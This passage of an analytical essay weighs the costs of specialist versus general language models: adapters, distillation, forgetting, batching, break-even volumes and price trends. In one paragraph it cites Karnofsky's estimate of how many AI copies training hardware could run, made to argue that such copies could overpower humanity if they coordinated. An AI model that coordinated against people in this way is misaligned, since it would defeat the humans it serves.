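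Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting to a new task needs only a simple change of this kind, and their tests support this. DeBERTa XXL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 91.1 on a set of language-understanding tests after full fine-tuning and 91.3 with an adapter of 4.7 million values. A GPT-3 adapter took up 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the full model's size, and training memory fell to 350 gigabytes. A company could store GPT-3 with 100 adapters in 354 gigabytes, whereas 100 fully fine-tuned copies would fill 35 terabytes. It could also serve many adapters from one copy of the model.

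Before deploying the specialist, the developer can add BA to W once. Running the combined matrix takes exactly as long as running W, and subtracting BA restores the general model.

Unlike a special-purpose chip, a model specialized through fine-tuning or adapters is no cheaper to run, though it can be better at its task. A fine-tuned GPT-3 still uses all 175 billion weights for each word fragment, however narrow its task. To get the savings that Ceze expects from specialists, a developer also needs a smaller network.

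### Distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the simpler version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce the text. In the other version, the student learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next fragment. If the teacher gives fragment a the probability p(a) and the student gives it q(a), training tries to minimise this loss at each position:

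loss = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

The sum runs over every fragment in the vocabulary. Suppose the training text is "the cat sat on the mat". Given all but the last word, the teacher assigns 60% to "mat", 30% to "sofa" and 10% to "moon". A student that assigns them 50%, 25% and 25% has a loss of 0.97. The lowest possible loss is 0.90, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's. Ordinary training on the same sentence would only push "mat" towards 100%, so the student would not learn from it that "sofa" is more likely than "moon".

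Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when distillation is worth doing. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion fragments of English web text. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's error on new text to within about 1%, using the student's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the teacher's error. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's error.

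Distillation beat ordinary training only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough text and computation, ordinary training always caught up. If a developer must train a teacher just to make one student, using the whole budget to train the student directly gives a better result.

Running an existing teacher still takes computation. If a teacher with 10 billion weights supplies probabilities for 100 billion fragments, it performs about 2 × 10^21 operations. Training a student with 1 billion weights on those fragments takes 6 × 10^20, less than a third as many. A developer can store the probabilities and reuse them for more students, so the teacher's computation per student falls as the number of students grows, much as the cost of a mask set per chip falls as more chips are made.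 Busbridge and colleagues studied small general models, not specialists, but a developer of specialist students would also need to run the teacher and train the students.

The best-known use of the simpler version is in *DeepSeek-R1*. The researchers compiled 800,000 samples with the R1 model, which has 671 billion weights, and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them. The students received no reinforcement learning. Four of them were versions of Qwen, and they scored as follows on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

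| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The researchers also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME, far below the 72.6% of the distilled version. Training on a strong teacher model's answers improved Qwen more than reinforcement learning did, and took much less computation.

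Later work used less data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes distilling a 32-billion-weight model with 920 samples on 16 GPUs, whereas reinforcement learning typically takes more than 64 GPUs and over 48 hours. In *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026), training runs for much smaller students, with 120 million to 1.1 billion weights, took 3 to 30 GPU-hours, or $6 to $60 at the same rental price.

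DeepSeek has since used distillation in the opposite direction, to turn specialists into a generalist. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company fine-tuned separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and programming, gave each its own reinforcement learning, and then distilled more than ten of them into one general model. During distillation, the general model writes its own text, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the specialist that suits the task. The previous version had instead used a single stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. Teaching the skills separately and then combining them avoids some of the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warn of, while still producing a generalist.

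### Modules written directly into the weights

A developer can also change a network without training it. In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, write small modules directly as weights and attach them to general models whose own weights stayed fixed. The agent ran a model on a benchmark and searched its mistakes for a pattern that a small module could correct. It wrote the module, attached it, kept it if the score rose, and repeated the process.

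One module is an exact calculator, which raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. Another detects a probable mistake and makes the model reconsider. Each module stays off until an input calls for it, and until then the model's calculations are identical to the original's, bit for bit. The main tests used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a model with only 0.6 billion weights. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions:

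| Benchmark | Model alone | Modules only | Reinforcement learning only | Reinforcement learning with modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 41% | 55% | 54% | 60% |
| IFEval | 13% | 35% | 46% | 48% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reached 68% alone and 80% with modules attached. Adding eight modules after reinforcement learning raised the score to 83%. In a different set-up, 14 modules raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on IFEval from 58% to 72%.

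The modules alone matched reinforcement learning on one benchmark and fell well short of it on another. The agent chose modules because they raised these scores, so the gains may be smaller on work less like the benchmarks. Large models also make fewer of the simple errors that such modules correct.

Still, this is the closest thing in neural networks to what a chip designer does. The agent adds an exact block for one function, and people can read and test that block separately. A LoRA adapter instead spreads a learned change across the model's matrices. Unlike a circuit, the block doesn't have to be manufactured, and the developer can remove it afterwards.

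### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network's skills share the same weights, so training for one task can damage performance on others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four general models, each with 1 billion weights, on a dataset of assistant conversations, then tested them on six tasks unrelated to following instructions. Every model lost some general ability. The loss was smaller when training adjusted the weights in smaller steps, even among models that fit the conversations equally well. Larger steps moved the models' internal representations further from the originals for the same improvement.

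Some forgetting doesn't harm a specialist, since a model that codes invoices doesn't need to write poetry. But a developer can't easily tell which skills a narrow task uses, as Drexler's example of translation suggests. Forgetting also affects only the retrained copy, so the developer still has the original file and, if the retraining used an adapter, can detach it.

Repeated training can also damage a network's ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early ones, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse. In another experiment, they added five kinds of object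 at a time to those a larger network had to recognise. Training on the earlier kinds helped at first, but by the time the network had 100 kinds to recognise, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all of them.

Dohare and colleagues also found that keeping the weights small helped preserve plasticity, as did continually resetting a tiny fraction of the network's least-used units to random values. Loss of plasticity is therefore a fault of the usual training methods, and neural networks can avoid it.

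Language models also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, though slowly. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each language per cycle. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, a language outside the rotation. The two smallest models got worse at learning it after the first cycle. A model with 83 million weights began to get worse only after the seventh, and the largest improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues doubt that size alone can prevent the problem.

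Seven cycles come to 280 billion fragments, far more than a typical fine-tuning run uses. Loss of plasticity is therefore a small worry for a developer who specialises a fresh copy of a general model once, but a larger one for anyone who hopes to keep the same network current for years by retraining it. Dohare and colleagues report that developers who gain a lot of new data usually start again from random weights, adding the new examples to everything they used before. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars.

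The original training can also make a model harder to alter. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, a general model with 1 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion fragments of text was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. But after both were fine-tuned on the same assistant conversations, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on reasoning questions. In separate experiments with much smaller models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models that had been trained longer.

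Rofin and colleagues trace the effect to the common practice of making training steps smaller towards the end of a run. This leaves the weights at a point where small changes raise the error steeply, so later fine-tuning destroys more of what the model had learned. If they are right, developers could reduce the problem by changing how they finish the original training.

The effect may not matter much for large models. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion fragments. In OLMo-1B it appeared beyond about 2,500 fragments per weight. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion fragments, or about 21 per weight. It uses only 49 billion of its weights for each fragment; counting only those gives a ratio of about 670, and nobody has established which count is relevant.

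### What a small student can hold

As the distilled Qwen models shrink, their scores fall more on science questions than on math. From R1 to the smallest student, the MATH-500 score drops by 13 points, while the science score drops by 38, to not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The science questions require more factual knowledge, and facts seem to take up more weights than methods of calculation.

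A comparison in *DeepSeek-V4* also supports this, although it involves no distillation. DeepSeek trained a model with 284 billion weights and another with 1.6 trillion on almost the same amount of text. Before any specialisation, the smaller model scored 90.8% on school mathematics, against 92.6% for the larger. On two tests of factual recall, the smaller model scored 30.1% and 33.9%, against 55.2% and 62.6% for the larger. A small specialist can therefore be strong on tasks that depend on a method, but weak on tasks that depend on many facts unless it can look them up.

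Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it closely. *BRIDGE* (2025) gets around this problem with a medium-sized model that learns from the large teacher and then teaches the small students. The method also limits how often the developer has to query the expensive teacher. On a test of medical concepts, the medium-sized model reached 86% accuracy with only 10% of the possible queries. The students kept improving with more data, however, and the paper recommends using 50–70% of the possible queries where the students' performance matters most.

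### The cost of data and testing

Computation may be the smaller part of the cost of a specialist. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), an essay by a computer scientist who worked on accounting software, describes assigning invoices to a company's internal accounts. A general model can read the vendor's name and the total, but the account code isn't printed on the invoice because the vendor does not know the client's accounting system. Clerks in the same company code similar invoices differently, and a finished invoice rarely shows why they chose a code.

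Someone therefore has to collect the examples and settle the disagreements. If an accountant who costs $50 an hour spent five minutes labeling each of 10,000 invoices, the labels would cost about $42,000, roughly 12 times the computing bill for the *Glasseek* search agent. Cheaper GPUs would not reduce this cost, just as cheaper silicon does not reduce the cost of rewriting software for a new chip.

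A teacher model can replace the accountant only on tasks it can answer correctly. It often can in mathematics, where a program can check the result. Creating the fine-tuning data for *DeepSeek-R1* took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 of the project's $294,000, a total that excludes the general model it started from. Tasks without a clear right answer have traditionally needed many human judgements. DeepSeek needed fewer for its V4 models because it gave the model written criteria and trained it to grade its own attempts. This saves labour when someone can write down the criteria, which the accounting clerks have not done.

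Testing also adds to the cost. A model's answers vary between attempts, so the R1 paper averages its results over 64 answers to each AIME and science question. Retraining can also make a model forget skills it wasn't being trained on, so a careful developer has to test those too, and repeat the tests for each new version.

### Rebuilding from a newer general model

A specialist made by retraining a general model need not fall behind as a special-purpose chip does, because its developer can retrain each better general model in the same way. DeepSeek did something close to this when it adapted the specialist training it had used for V3.2 to its V4 models.

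The data, tests and training procedure carry over to the new model, but an adapter usually does not, because its values are changes to one particular set of weights. After Papailiopoulos refitted the input and output connections of modules written for Qwen3-0.6B, they also worked on Qwen3-1.7B and in some other model families, and helped a 4-billion-weight model a little.

The factor (e^(rm) − 1)/(rm) from the chip formula shows how much rebuilding helps. With general improvement of 48% a year and a four-year chip life, the factor was 2.42, so a special-purpose chip needs a 2.42-fold initial lead at equal price. If a developer rebuilds a specialist model every six months, m is 0.5 and the factor is 1.10, so an initial lead of 10% would be enough at the same cost per answer.

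This assumes that specialisation gives the same proportional lead each time, which is doubtful. The next general model may already have learned most of what made the specialist better, in which case the developer would pay to train and test a new specialist and gain little. This is less of a risk for specialists built on private information, such as a company's account codes, because a general model can't learn that information from public text.

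Cheap retraining also helps generalists. Before a chat service answers, it has to do several small jobs, such as deciding whether to search the web and writing the search queries. Developers used to give these jobs to a separate small model, which had to read the whole conversation again. DeepSeek replaced that specialist, even though its task was narrow and its network small, by training the general V4 models to do the jobs when the system adds a special marker to the end of the text. The general model can reuse the processing it has already done on the conversation, so the answer starts sooner and DeepSeek has one less model to maintain.

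But a company that publishes its general model's weights cannot keep this flexibility to itself. Alibaba paid to train Qwen, and others turned it into a search agent for a few thousand dollars and into a mathematics model with 800,000 of DeepSeek's samples. Each better open model gives them a better starting point. *Depth Over Breadth* concludes that breadth has become a commodity and that the lasting advantage belongs to whoever understands a particular field. However, using that knowledge does not require a specialist model, since it can also go into a general model's prompt.

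## The cost of copies, and whether volume still matters

Once a developer has trained a model, they can duplicate it by copying a file. A network of 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 14 gigabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can send in about two minutes. To make another chip, a chip maker has to buy more silicon, print every layer again and test the result.

Running a copy costs money because its weights have to stay in some chip's memory for as long as anyone uses it, and the chip draws power and takes up space in a data centre. Most of the expense is hardware. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. A developer can give away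 a million copies of a model for almost nothing, but somebody has to supply the chips to run them all at once.

### How many copies the training hardware could run

Training a large model takes so much computation that the same hardware could then run many copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, estimated how many in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AI systems no more intelligent than people could overpower humanity through sheer numbers if they coordinated against it.

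Karnofsky took his framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation it would take to train and run an AI system with transformative effects. He imagined one system, finished around 2036, that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can do. He assumed training it would take 10^30 operations and running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, and that many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

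The same division gives a much smaller answer for a present-day model. Training takes about three times as much computation per fragment of text as generation does, so the computation that trained DeepSeek's larger V4 model on 33 trillion fragments could have generated 99 trillion. A copy that continuously writes ten fragments a second produces 315 million in a year, so the same computation could have run about 314,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's imagined training run uses about 100,000 times as much computation as DeepSeek's, but each of his copies takes about 100 times as much to run, so he gets about 1,000 times as many copies.

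Both calculations count only arithmetic, and a developer who rented the training hardware would have to pay for it again. Later estimates for a single company fall between the two. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and that clusters will be large enough by about 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power.

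In October 2026, Epoch AI made a worldwide estimate based on chips' memory rather than their arithmetic capacity. It estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, the most capable of their day, or billions if they used efficient open models.

One set of weights can thus do millions of different jobs at once. Drexler argues that the world's AI capacity should greatly exceed that of any one system, but much of that capacity could consist of copies of one system. Still, the gap between 171 million and billions also shows how much more the same hardware can do with a model that is cheaper to run, which is what Ceze wants from specialists.

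### Markets too small for a chip

A special-purpose chip needs a minimum production run because each design has its own masks, and the maker has to order chips before knowing how many will sell. For a new chip used only in the 19 B-2 bombers, the masks would cost about $50,000 per aircraft. If the fleet needed a specialist model instead, and retraining cost $3,550 as it did for the *Glasseek* search agent, that would be about $187 per aircraft. The developer could make a twentieth copy the day someone asked for it, so there would be no unsold stock.

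The copies also run on chips that the developer did not design and many other customers buy. A specialist model with a single user, unlike a special-purpose chip with a single user, therefore benefits from the production volume of a widely sold GPU. The developer still has to recover the cost of data, training and testing, but can spread it over the answers the model gives rather than over manufactured units. Counted in answers, a hospital that runs a million scans a year through one copy has as much volume as a thousand clinics that run a thousand scans each.

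Volume still matters in other ways, starting with the general model from which most specialists descend.

### The training bill of a general model

Frontier models cost more to train each year. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost was growing 3.5-fold a year and the computation used was growing fivefold. Two years earlier, it had measured cost growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data, in which the costliest run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Tenfold growth in a little over three years is only a doubling each year, so these estimates of the pace differ.

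The final training run is also a small part of development spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went into the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, training data generation and other research. Spread over a trillion answers, $5 billion would add half a cent to the cost of each, but over a billion answers it would add $5, and almost nobody would use the model for everyday questions.

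A general model needs many users for the same reason a general-purpose chip does, and it can attract them because it serves many kinds of work. Their payments help finance the next model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A specialist derived from an open general model avoids this cost because someone else has already paid it. Imitators can avoid part of it too. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leader could match the result for a fraction of the cost. A chip company's rivals can also study its products, but they still have to pay for their own masks.

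But part of a general model's cost doesn't shrink with volume. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent gains from reinforcement learning come mainly from models writing longer chains of reasoning, and each user has to pay for that extra text. From charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model, he estimated that matching the effect of 100 times more computation per answer would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If he is right, general models' costs are moving from training, which all users share, to inference, which recurs with every answer.

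Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the burden lasts. Ord's estimate relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods can change the slope. More importantly, answers that are expensive for a new model to produce at first soon become cheap, because smaller models learn to imitate the reasoning and newer ones reach the same answers in fewer steps.

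### Fitting a system to one job

Many firms need an AI system fitted to their own work, and a small firm has few uses over which to spread the cost. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated when such a system would be worth its cost for computer vision tasks, such as inspecting products and reading medical scans. The group included Neil Thompson, co-author of the chip model. They assumed a firm would fine-tune an existing vision network, so the systems in their study are specialists derived from general models.

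The engineering cost $1,765,000 for a six-month project and $242,840 a year for maintenance, before any spending on data or computation. Both figures come from one case study of a system that predicted time series rather than recognising images, so they are a rough guide at best. Svanberg and colleagues also considered a "bare-bones" project with free data, free computation and a small team, which would cost $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain.

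Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that took over this task would save about $14,000 a year in wages. They assume the system lasts five years and discount future money at 5% a year, which makes those savings worth about $65,000 today. On the same basis, the bare-bones system costs about $723,000 and the engineering for the full one about $2.9 million. Roughly eleven such bakeries would have to share the bare-bones system for it to pay for itself, and 44 would have to share the full one.

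Svanberg and colleagues call this threshold the "minimum viable scale", and few American firms reached it. Firms could save money by automating work that accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks. The share rose to 49% with bare-bones costs, and to 88% if a single system could serve each task across the whole economy. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. The price of computing made little difference to these results, while engineering, data and the required accuracy mattered more. An article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls such customisation the "last mile" and contrasts the 23% with the 80% of vision tasks that it was technically feasible to automate.

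A vendor could reach the necessary volume by selling one system to many firms, but Svanberg and colleagues expected this to be slow. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, firms may refuse to share their data, and salespeople have to win over customers one by one.

They also doubted that general models would displace specialised ones, for two reasons. The first was that progress in general models might slow, but it has not. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The second was that some tasks depend on private data. One manufacturer, for example, wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and developers of general models were unlikely to have labelled pictures of those parts. Private data is still a good reason to customise a model,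 although a general model might now be able to identify the parts with a catalogue in its prompt.

Thompson and three of his co-authors returned to the subject in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi et al., 2026), with a different model that lets a firm automate part of a task and leave the difficult cases to people. This is often the cheapest choice, because going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. The paper finds that about 11% of the pay for visual tasks is worth automating for individual firms, most of it partially. The earlier figure was 23%, but the methods differ too much for the drop to show that automation has become less attractive. As before, the share rises sharply when many firms use the same system, and the larger market also justifies a more accurate one.

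Neither calculation accounts for AI doing the engineering, which was the largest item in the original budget. If agents can build and test such systems cheaply, as Papailiopoulos's agent did with its small modules, fewer bakeries will have to share the cost of each system.

### One reading of the weights for many users

A chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for weights. To produce each fragment, it has to read the model's weights from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text so far. If several people are using the same model, the chip can read each weight once and apply it to everyone's text. This is called batching. For a model that uses all its weights at every step, and with memory speed as the only limit:

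fragments per second = memory bandwidth × number of users / size of the weights

Suppose a chip can read 3.35 terabytes a second, as Nvidia's H100 can. A company could use it in either of these ways:

- **An 8 GB specialist with one user:** the chip reads the weights about 420 times a second and produces 420 fragments.
- **A 64 GB generalist with 64 users:** the chip reads the weights about 52 times a second and produces 64 fragments each time, or about 3,350 in total.

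The specialist's one user gets answers eight times as fast as each of the generalist's users, but the generalist produces eight times as much text from the same chip. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million fragments of text would cost about $1.33 from the specialist and $0.17 from the generalist. Ceze's argument that smaller models are cheaper to run fails here because the small model has too few users.

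With eight simultaneous users, the specialist would also produce 3,350 fragments a second and the costs would be equal. With 64, it would produce 26,800 and cost an eighth as much as the generalist. The generalist is cheaper only because more people use it, and it would lose that advantage once the specialist had eight simultaneous users.

Real chips are also limited by arithmetic speed and memory. Each extra user adds multiplications even when no extra reading is necessary, so in a large enough batch the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Beyond that point, adding users no longer lowers the cost per fragment, and the model with fewer weights in use costs less. Each conversation also takes up memory. If the chip has 80 GB, the generalist's weights leave 16 GB, or 250 MB for each of its 64 users.

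Large general models that route each fragment through only some of their weights depend even more on volume. Different users need different weights, so each weight read from memory serves fewer users. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Price of Progress* that routing and communication overhead makes such models less efficient at small scale. Among open models tested on a set of graduate-level science questions, they found that routed models offered the best value at moderate and high scores, while models that use all their weights were cheaper at the lowest scores.

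### Sharing one base model among many specialists

Adapters let specialists with few users share a batch. In the LoRA formula, Wx + BAx, only B and A differ from one specialist to the next. The chip can read W once and compute Wx for everyone, then compute BAx for each user with that user's adapter. The developer can't merge the adapters into W beforehand, as one would for a single specialist, because the specialists all have to use the same W.

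Suppose 64 users of the 64 GB model each have a different adapter. If each adapter is a ten-thousandth of the model's size, like the ones for GPT-3, the 64 adapters together add 0.4 GB to each reading, and output falls by less than 1%, to about 3,330 fragments a second. If each adapter is 0.8% of the model's size, together they add 32 GB, output falls by a third, to about 2,230, and the model and adapters no longer fit on an 80 GB chip. Without adapters, the 64 users would need 64 separate models on 64 chips, and each chip would produce only 52 fragments a second.

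A specialist with only one user can therefore run almost as cheaply as the general model beneath it, but not more cheaply. To save money, the company could attach the adapters to a smaller, 8 GB model. With small adapters and 64 users, that model could produce close to 26,800 fragments a second, using about as many multiplications per second as the larger model needs to produce 3,350. This works only if one small model can learn all 64 jobs, and it may lack the facts that some of them require.

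### When a specialist repays its fixed cost

Suppose a company builds a cheap specialist and leaves it unchanged while general models get cheaper. The specialist has a fixed cost of F to build and costs c per use, where a use is one completed task. A general model that does the task equally well initially costs k times as much per use, or kc. If that price falls continuously at rate r, it is kc × e^(−rt) after t years.

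Each use of the specialist then saves the difference, c(ke^(−rt) − 1). The saving reaches zero when the general model's price has fallen to c, which happens after T = ln(k)/r years. After that, the company should switch. With V uses a year, the total saving is the area under the curve up to T:

total saving = Vc × [k(1 − e^(−rT))/r − T]

Since e^(−rT) is 1/k at that moment, the expression in square brackets simplifies to (k − 1 − ln k)/r. Setting the total saving equal to F gives the break-even volume:

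V = F × r / (c(k − 1 − ln k))

The following inputs are illustrative. Let F be $50,000, a little more than the labels and computing for the invoice specialist would have cost. Let c be a tenth of a cent and k be 10, so the general model starts at one cent per use. If its price falls tenfold each year, r is ln(10), or 2.30, and the specialist breaks even at about 17 million uses a year. If the price halves each year, r is 0.69 and the specialist breaks even at about 5 million. One firm will rarely have 17 million invoices a year, but an accounting software company with many clients could have that many.

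In both cases the specialist needs about 17 million uses over its lifetime. With the tenfold fall, it has one year to reach that total before the general model is just as cheap, and with the halving it has 3.3 years. Faster improvement in general models shortens the time available but doesn't change the number of uses needed.

Fixed cost has a much larger effect, because V rises in direct proportion to it. At $30 million, the figure Thompson and Spanuth used for a chip on an older process, the specialist needs about 10 billion uses a year against the tenfold fall. The initial price ratio matters a great deal too. With F back at $50,000:

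| Initial price ratio (k) | General price falls tenfold a year | General price halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 million uses a year | 0.4 million uses a year |
| 10 | 17 million | 5 million |
| 2 | 375 million | 113 million |

A specialist that starts at half the general model's price saves at most a tenth of a cent per use. When the general model's price falls tenfold a year, the specialist loses that advantage in less than four months.

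### How fast general models get cheaper

The price that matters is that of the cheapest general model that can do the job. In 2025 Epoch AI tracked this price by choosing a benchmark score, finding the cheapest model that reached that score at each date, and fitting a trend. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4, at 12 cents per million tokens, beat GPT-4's score on graduate-level science questions. Depending on the benchmark and the score, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50.

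The highest of these rates are poor guides to what a business would save. The analysis left out reasoning models, which generate far more text per answer, and some developers may have trained their models on material too similar to the benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues instead multiplied each model's prices by the amount of text it processed to complete a test. For the models that offered the best value between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI accepted roughly the same range in February 2026 and acknowledged weaknesses in its earlier analysis. In its own example, the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, fell by about two-thirds in eight months.

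How fast prices fall also depends on the difficulty of the task. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on the science questions, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A specialist that does an easy job can therefore keep its price advantage for longer, but that advantage may be small because general models probably do easy jobs cheaply already. By the formula, a specialist with a twofold price advantage needs about 86 million uses a year if prices fall 1.7-fold a year, whereas one with a hundredfold advantage needs fewer than 2 million even if prices fall 31-fold. Difficult jobs are therefore the better market, provided a small specialist can do them.

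Uncertainty about the rate matters less than the range of estimates suggests, because r is a logarithm. With the original inputs, a 5- to 10-fold fall requires 12 to 17 million uses a year. Even a 900-fold fall would require only 51 million, although the specialist would then be obsolete in about four months.

Prices have continued to fall in 2026, at a pace that depends on the measure. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, close to the slower case in the example. These estimates are consistent with the faster figures, because an economy model of 2026 can do much more than one of 2024. The price firms actually paid per fragment fell 41% between March and September, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Roytburg (2026) in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for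 the trillion-dollar AI boom*. At that rate, the price would fall almost threefold in a year.

Prices also move in jumps, which the formula's smooth curve doesn't show. OpenAI announced a small general model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June 2026 and cut its price by 80% five weeks later. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that without the cut, Luna would have offered worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart. A company whose specialist was ten times cheaper than such a model would have found it only twice as cheap after the cut, and its saving per use would have fallen from 0.9 cents to 0.1 cents.

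The assumption that c stays constant is also doubtful. Cheaper hardware normally helps both kinds of model, so only the rest of the price decline hurts the specialist. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts this estimate at 3.22-fold, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. If algorithms were the only difference, a tenfold price ratio would last about two years instead of one.

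In 2026, however, the price of renting GPUs rose while the price of generated text fell, as *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports. A company that rented GPUs for its own specialist model saw its costs rise while the general models it competed with got cheaper. Large providers can absorb higher hardware costs more easily because they have enough users to fill their batches.

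Owners can rebuild the specialist on a newer base model with the same data and tests. Counting only the $3,550 for retraining, the rebuilt specialist would break even at just 1.2 million uses a year after the tenfold fall in prices, if it restores the tenfold price advantage.

General models now improve for their price much faster than general-purpose chips did even in 2000–2004, when performance per dollar rose 48% a year. That favours generalists, but the low cost of building a specialist favours specialists more strongly. With a chip's fixed cost of $30 million and 48% yearly improvement, and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives about 1.8 billion uses a year. The $50,000 specialist needs 17 million, about a hundredth as many, even though its general competitor gets ten times cheaper every year. Volume still matters for software, but a specialist model needs much less of it than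 a chip does if its fixed cost stays low. A firm that paid $1,765,000 for the full engineering project in Svanberg and colleagues' study would need about 600 million uses a year, which would remove most of the advantage over the chip.

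## Contests between general and specialist models so far

The break-even formula for a specialist assumes that the general model does the job equally well. This assumption is safe for chips, because a CPU and a TPU running the same network give practically the same answer and differ only in the time and energy they need. Two neural networks, however, can give different answers, so a specialist model can win either by being right more often or by producing each right answer at a lower cost. Only the cost advantage has a parallel in hardware, but most published contests measure how often the models are right.

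### What a fair contest requires

The models should belong to the same generation, since a general model from 2026 will beat most specialists from 2023 whether or not breadth is an advantage. They should cost about the same per answer, or the study should state the difference. The test questions should be new to both models, because older questions and their answers may have been in either model's training data. The study should also say whether the specialist was trained from random weights or from a general model.

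Few contests meet all of these conditions. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. But the models also differed in architecture, training scale and overall ability, so the paper does not conclude that medical training is useless.

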